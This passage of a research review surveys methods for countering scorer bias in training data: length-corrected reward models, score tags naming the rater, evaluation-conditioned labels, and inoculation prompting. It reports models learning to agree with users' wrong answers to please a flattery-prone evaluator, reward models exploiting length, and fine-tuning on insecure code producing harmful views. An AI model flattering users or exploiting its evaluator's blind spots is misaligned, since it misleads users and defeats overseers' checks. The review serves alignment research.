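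Zhao and colleagues argue that the model's lost agreement with human choices on longer responses shows only that it stopped using a shortcut. But some of that agreement may have reflected real quality, and they concede that people may have good reasons to prefer more detail. The preference data can't show how much, because the human choices may themselves be biased toward length.

The corrected rewards improved language models trained with them. With direct preference optimisation, Qwen2.5-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6 to 62.2 percent, while its answers became 30 percent shorter. Gemma2-9B's win rate rose from 57.4 to 59.5 percent, and its answers became 32 percent shorter. GPT-4 judged the answers, so these gains don't show that the answers were more accurate.

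#### Length that the user asked for

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object to making rewards independent of length, because length is part of what makes an answer good when a user asks for 150 words or less.

They first showed that some reward models depend little on the prompt. They trained six models on human preferences, then replaced each prompt in the test data with a random one. The models still made the same choice between the two responses in 85 to 90 percent of cases, and their agreement with the human choices hardly changed. The preferred response was the longer one in about 60 percent of the test pairs, so a model that always chose the longer response could roughly match the usual accuracy of 56 to 64 percent.

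Cai and colleagues add length instructions to the training prompts and modify the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula in which the chance that one response beats another depends on the difference between their rewards. The reward model learns to distinguish what the user wants to know from how long the answer should be. They report that this reduces length bias and makes models better at following length instructions.

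Both papers use their methods for reward models and preference optimisation, not for score tags. The corrections should also work for tags, since a tag passes on whatever the score contains. A developer could test this by tagging the same texts once with the original scores and once with the corrected ones, training a copy of a model on each version, and comparing the accuracy and length of their outputs.

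### Naming the scorer along with the score

A tag on a training text can name the scorer as well as the score, as in "Anna: 9". If j is the scorer, the tag multiplies the chance of a response by a factor proportional to p(s | x, y, j), which describes that scorer's habits instead of an average over all scorers.

Naming the rater in the tag helps first with differences in strictness. Suppose Ben gives a 9 to half of all answers and Carla to only one in ten. If they score equally many, five out of six 9s come from Ben, so a 9 without a name mostly reflects his generous standard. Dong and colleagues noticed such differences among the raters behind SteerLM. Their attribute model smooths them out by learning from everyone's ratings to predict a single set of scores. In their comparison, replacing the human ratings with these predictions raised the model's score from 98.1 to 102.7 percent of ChatGPT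 3.5's. The smoothing reduces noise and individual quirks but keeps any bias the raters share.

Naming the scorer keeps the quirks apart, so a user can choose among them. Suppose Anna and Ben both like length, but only Anna likes a confident tone and only Ben likes bulleted lists:

Anna's score = T + 0.5 · length + 0.5 · confidence + noise

Ben's score = T + 0.5 · length + 0.5 · lists + noise

With the same variances as before and independent noise, different requests give these expected values:

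| Request | Truth | Length | Confidence | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, scorer not named | 1.71 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 from Ben | 1.71 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 3 from Anna and 3 from Ben | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 from Anna and 3.5 from Ben | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A user who doesn't mind lists can request a score of 3 from Ben and avoid the confident tone without losing any truth. The last two requests are possible only if both people scored the same texts. If they did, requesting a slightly lower score from Anna than from Ben removes the confident tone while keeping the higher level of truth. The length bias remains in every row because both scorers have it.

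A scorer without the shared bias would help. A developer could have experts score a small set of answers and tag those scores "Expert", while tagging the rest with the names of ordinary raters. When asked for "Expert: 9", the model could then draw on everything it had learned from the larger set. With few expert scores, though, it might treat an expert's 9 like anybody else's.

The number of combinations of scorer and score also limits the method. With 100 scorers and ten possible scores, 60,000 responses average only 60 examples per tag. The model can learn a rare combination only by generalising from the same scorer's other scores and from other scorers.

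The image generator with seven score tags is close to a test of this idea, because each tag had its own scorer. Requesting a lower aesthetic score while leaving the other tags unchanged made its images more accurate, so separate tags let a user reduce one scorer's influence. A similar test for text would have several raters or reward models score the same answers and give each scorer its own tag. Checking the model's answers against an answer key would then show whether changing one scorer's tag removes that scorer's bias without lowering accuracy.

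### Describing the scorer's standard in words

A model has to be trained on enough examples before it can use a tag that names an evaluator, but it may be able to use a description of the evaluator from the start. *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training* proposes labeling each training text with a description of how it will be evaluated. When the model is in use, the label describes a better evaluator than any in training. The hope is that the model will have learned to fit its answers to the description, even when the description is new.

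#### Political slant

In the first experiment, the researchers produced about 1,900 short news articles, each with one of four political slants, from strongly left to strongly right. They then fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.2 3B to write these articles, and asked for an unbiased article in every prompt. The first copy's prompts contained nothing else, the second's included a label that gave the evaluator the same slant as the article, and the third's included a label with a slant chosen at random.

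When the copies wrote new articles, the prompts for both labelled copies described an unbiased evaluator, which neither had seen in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the bias of the articles on a scale from 0 to 10. The copy with matching labels wrote articles with an average bias score 53.9 percent lower than the copy without labels and 41.8 percent lower than the copy with random labels. None of its articles failed a test of objectivity, while about a quarter of those from the other two copies did.

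These percentages imply that random labels alone lowered the measured bias by about 21 percent. Part of the effect therefore came from the word "unbiased" in the label, and the rest came from the link the model had learned between label and slant. The copy with matching labels beat the copy with random labels on only 60.5 percent of the topics, so the average gain may depend heavily on topics where the random-label copy did badly.

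The labels in this experiment describe the article's slant more than an evaluator's standard, since no evaluator scored the training articles. They work much like SteerLM's attribute tags, except that the requested value, "unbiased", never occurred in the data. That value lies between left and right, so the model may generalise to it more easily than to a standard beyond anything in training.

#### Agreement with the user

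The second experiment used evaluators of different quality. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and reinforcement learning rewarded it as follows, with s for how easily flattery sways the evaluator:

| | The user's answer is right | The user's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model says "correct" | the larger of 1 and s | s |
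| The model says "incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

If the model thinks the user is right with probability p, saying "correct" earns p + (1 − p) · s on average, and saying "incorrect" earns 1 − p. With s = 0, the model should say "correct" only if p is above one half. With s = 0.5, it should say "correct" whenever p is above one third, and with s above 1, it should always agree with the user.

In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label expressed it as a "suggestibility level" between 33 and 100 percent, so training included no evaluator that flattery couldn't sway. When the researchers set the label to 0 percent, the model was more accurate and approved fewer wrong answers than models trained without labels or with random ones.

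Stricter labels brought the rate of wrongly approved answers close to zero, but the rate rose slightly when the label was near 0 percent. The researchers aren't sure why, but suggest that the model generalises less well as the label moves further from those in training. If so, using the ideal label has the same problem as asking for a 10 when no training text scored above 9, and a label close to the strictest one in training may work better.

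The result also depended on careful tuning. The researchers had to put the label in bold, express it as a percentage and encourage varied answers during training, because otherwise the model could learn to ignore the label. The political experiment needed little tuning of this kind.

#### Objections to the method

A commenter on the post objected that the first experiment may only restore an ability that fine-tuning on slanted articles had damaged. Before fine-tuning, 97.5 percent of the Llama model's articles passed the objectivity test when the label described an unbiased evaluator, which supports the objection. The researchers accept the point but say they exaggerated the problem on purpose, to see an effect in a small experiment.

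The objection is weaker against the second experiment. The original Qwen model approved 47.3 percent of the wrong answers under the same kind of label, and training with labels brought the rate well below that. But a model of this size can easily learn one-digit addition from the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that a label can bring out knowledge that the evaluators lack.

A fair comparison would also include a model trained only with the strictest evaluator available. If that model did equally well, developers could filter the data and leave out the labels. The commenter asked for this comparison in the political experiment, and the researchers plan to add it.

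Another objection is that a model may not take the label at face value. It might learn that every label, however worded, refers to a real, imperfect evaluator, and treat a perfect evaluator as fictional. The researchers reply that the model will probably rely on the description to some extent, especially where it is uncertain about the evaluator, but they regard the question as open.

The commenter also suggested replacing the descriptions with random identifiers. If these worked as well as the descriptions for values seen in training, the model would be learning each evaluator's habits from the examples, as with "Anna: 9". But a random identifier can't describe an evaluator the model has never seen, so only a meaningful label could produce the intended improvement beyond the training data.

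#### Naming the unwanted trait instead

A developer can also add a description of the fault to the training prompts, then leave it out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English and still often used capitals. When the training prompts described the capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without capitals.

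They explain the result by how surprising the training text is. Without the instruction, a Spanish word might have a probability of 0.01 and a penalty of 4.6, so training pushes the model hard toward Spanish in general. With the instruction, the probability might be 0.9 and the penalty 0.1, which leaves little to learn. The capitals are still surprising, so the model learns those.

This explains why the wording matters here. "Good" and "bad" tokens get their meaning from the contrast between the texts they mark. An instruction that precedes every text offers no such contrast, so it works only if the model already connects it with the trait. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a Qwen model to associate "You are Alice" with capital letters and "You are Bob" with Spanish. Such a prompt worked as an inoculation only after this training. An identity tag can therefore also serve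 as an inoculation once the model has learned to associate it with the labeler's habits.

Tan and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. Fine-tuning on narrow data, such as code with security holes, can make a model express harmful views on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this effect in three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Neither a meaningless string nor a harmless sentence about writing code helped when used in its place.

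The method also has failures. In GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also made the model learn to write in capitals less well, though this didn't happen in a Qwen model. The unwanted trait can also come back. A model inoculated against the effects of insecure code still gave harmful answers when the prompt included "You write insecure code", a sentence that hadn't appeared in its training.

A developer could use the method against a scorer's preference for length by putting "You pad your answers" before the long, high-scoring texts and leaving the sentence out when the model is used. If those answers are long because they contain more facts, the instruction is false, and the model might learn to leave out the facts along with the padding. The developer can't write a specific instruction for errors that the scorer missed, and a general warning that the text may contain mistakes would apply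 equally to the correct answers.
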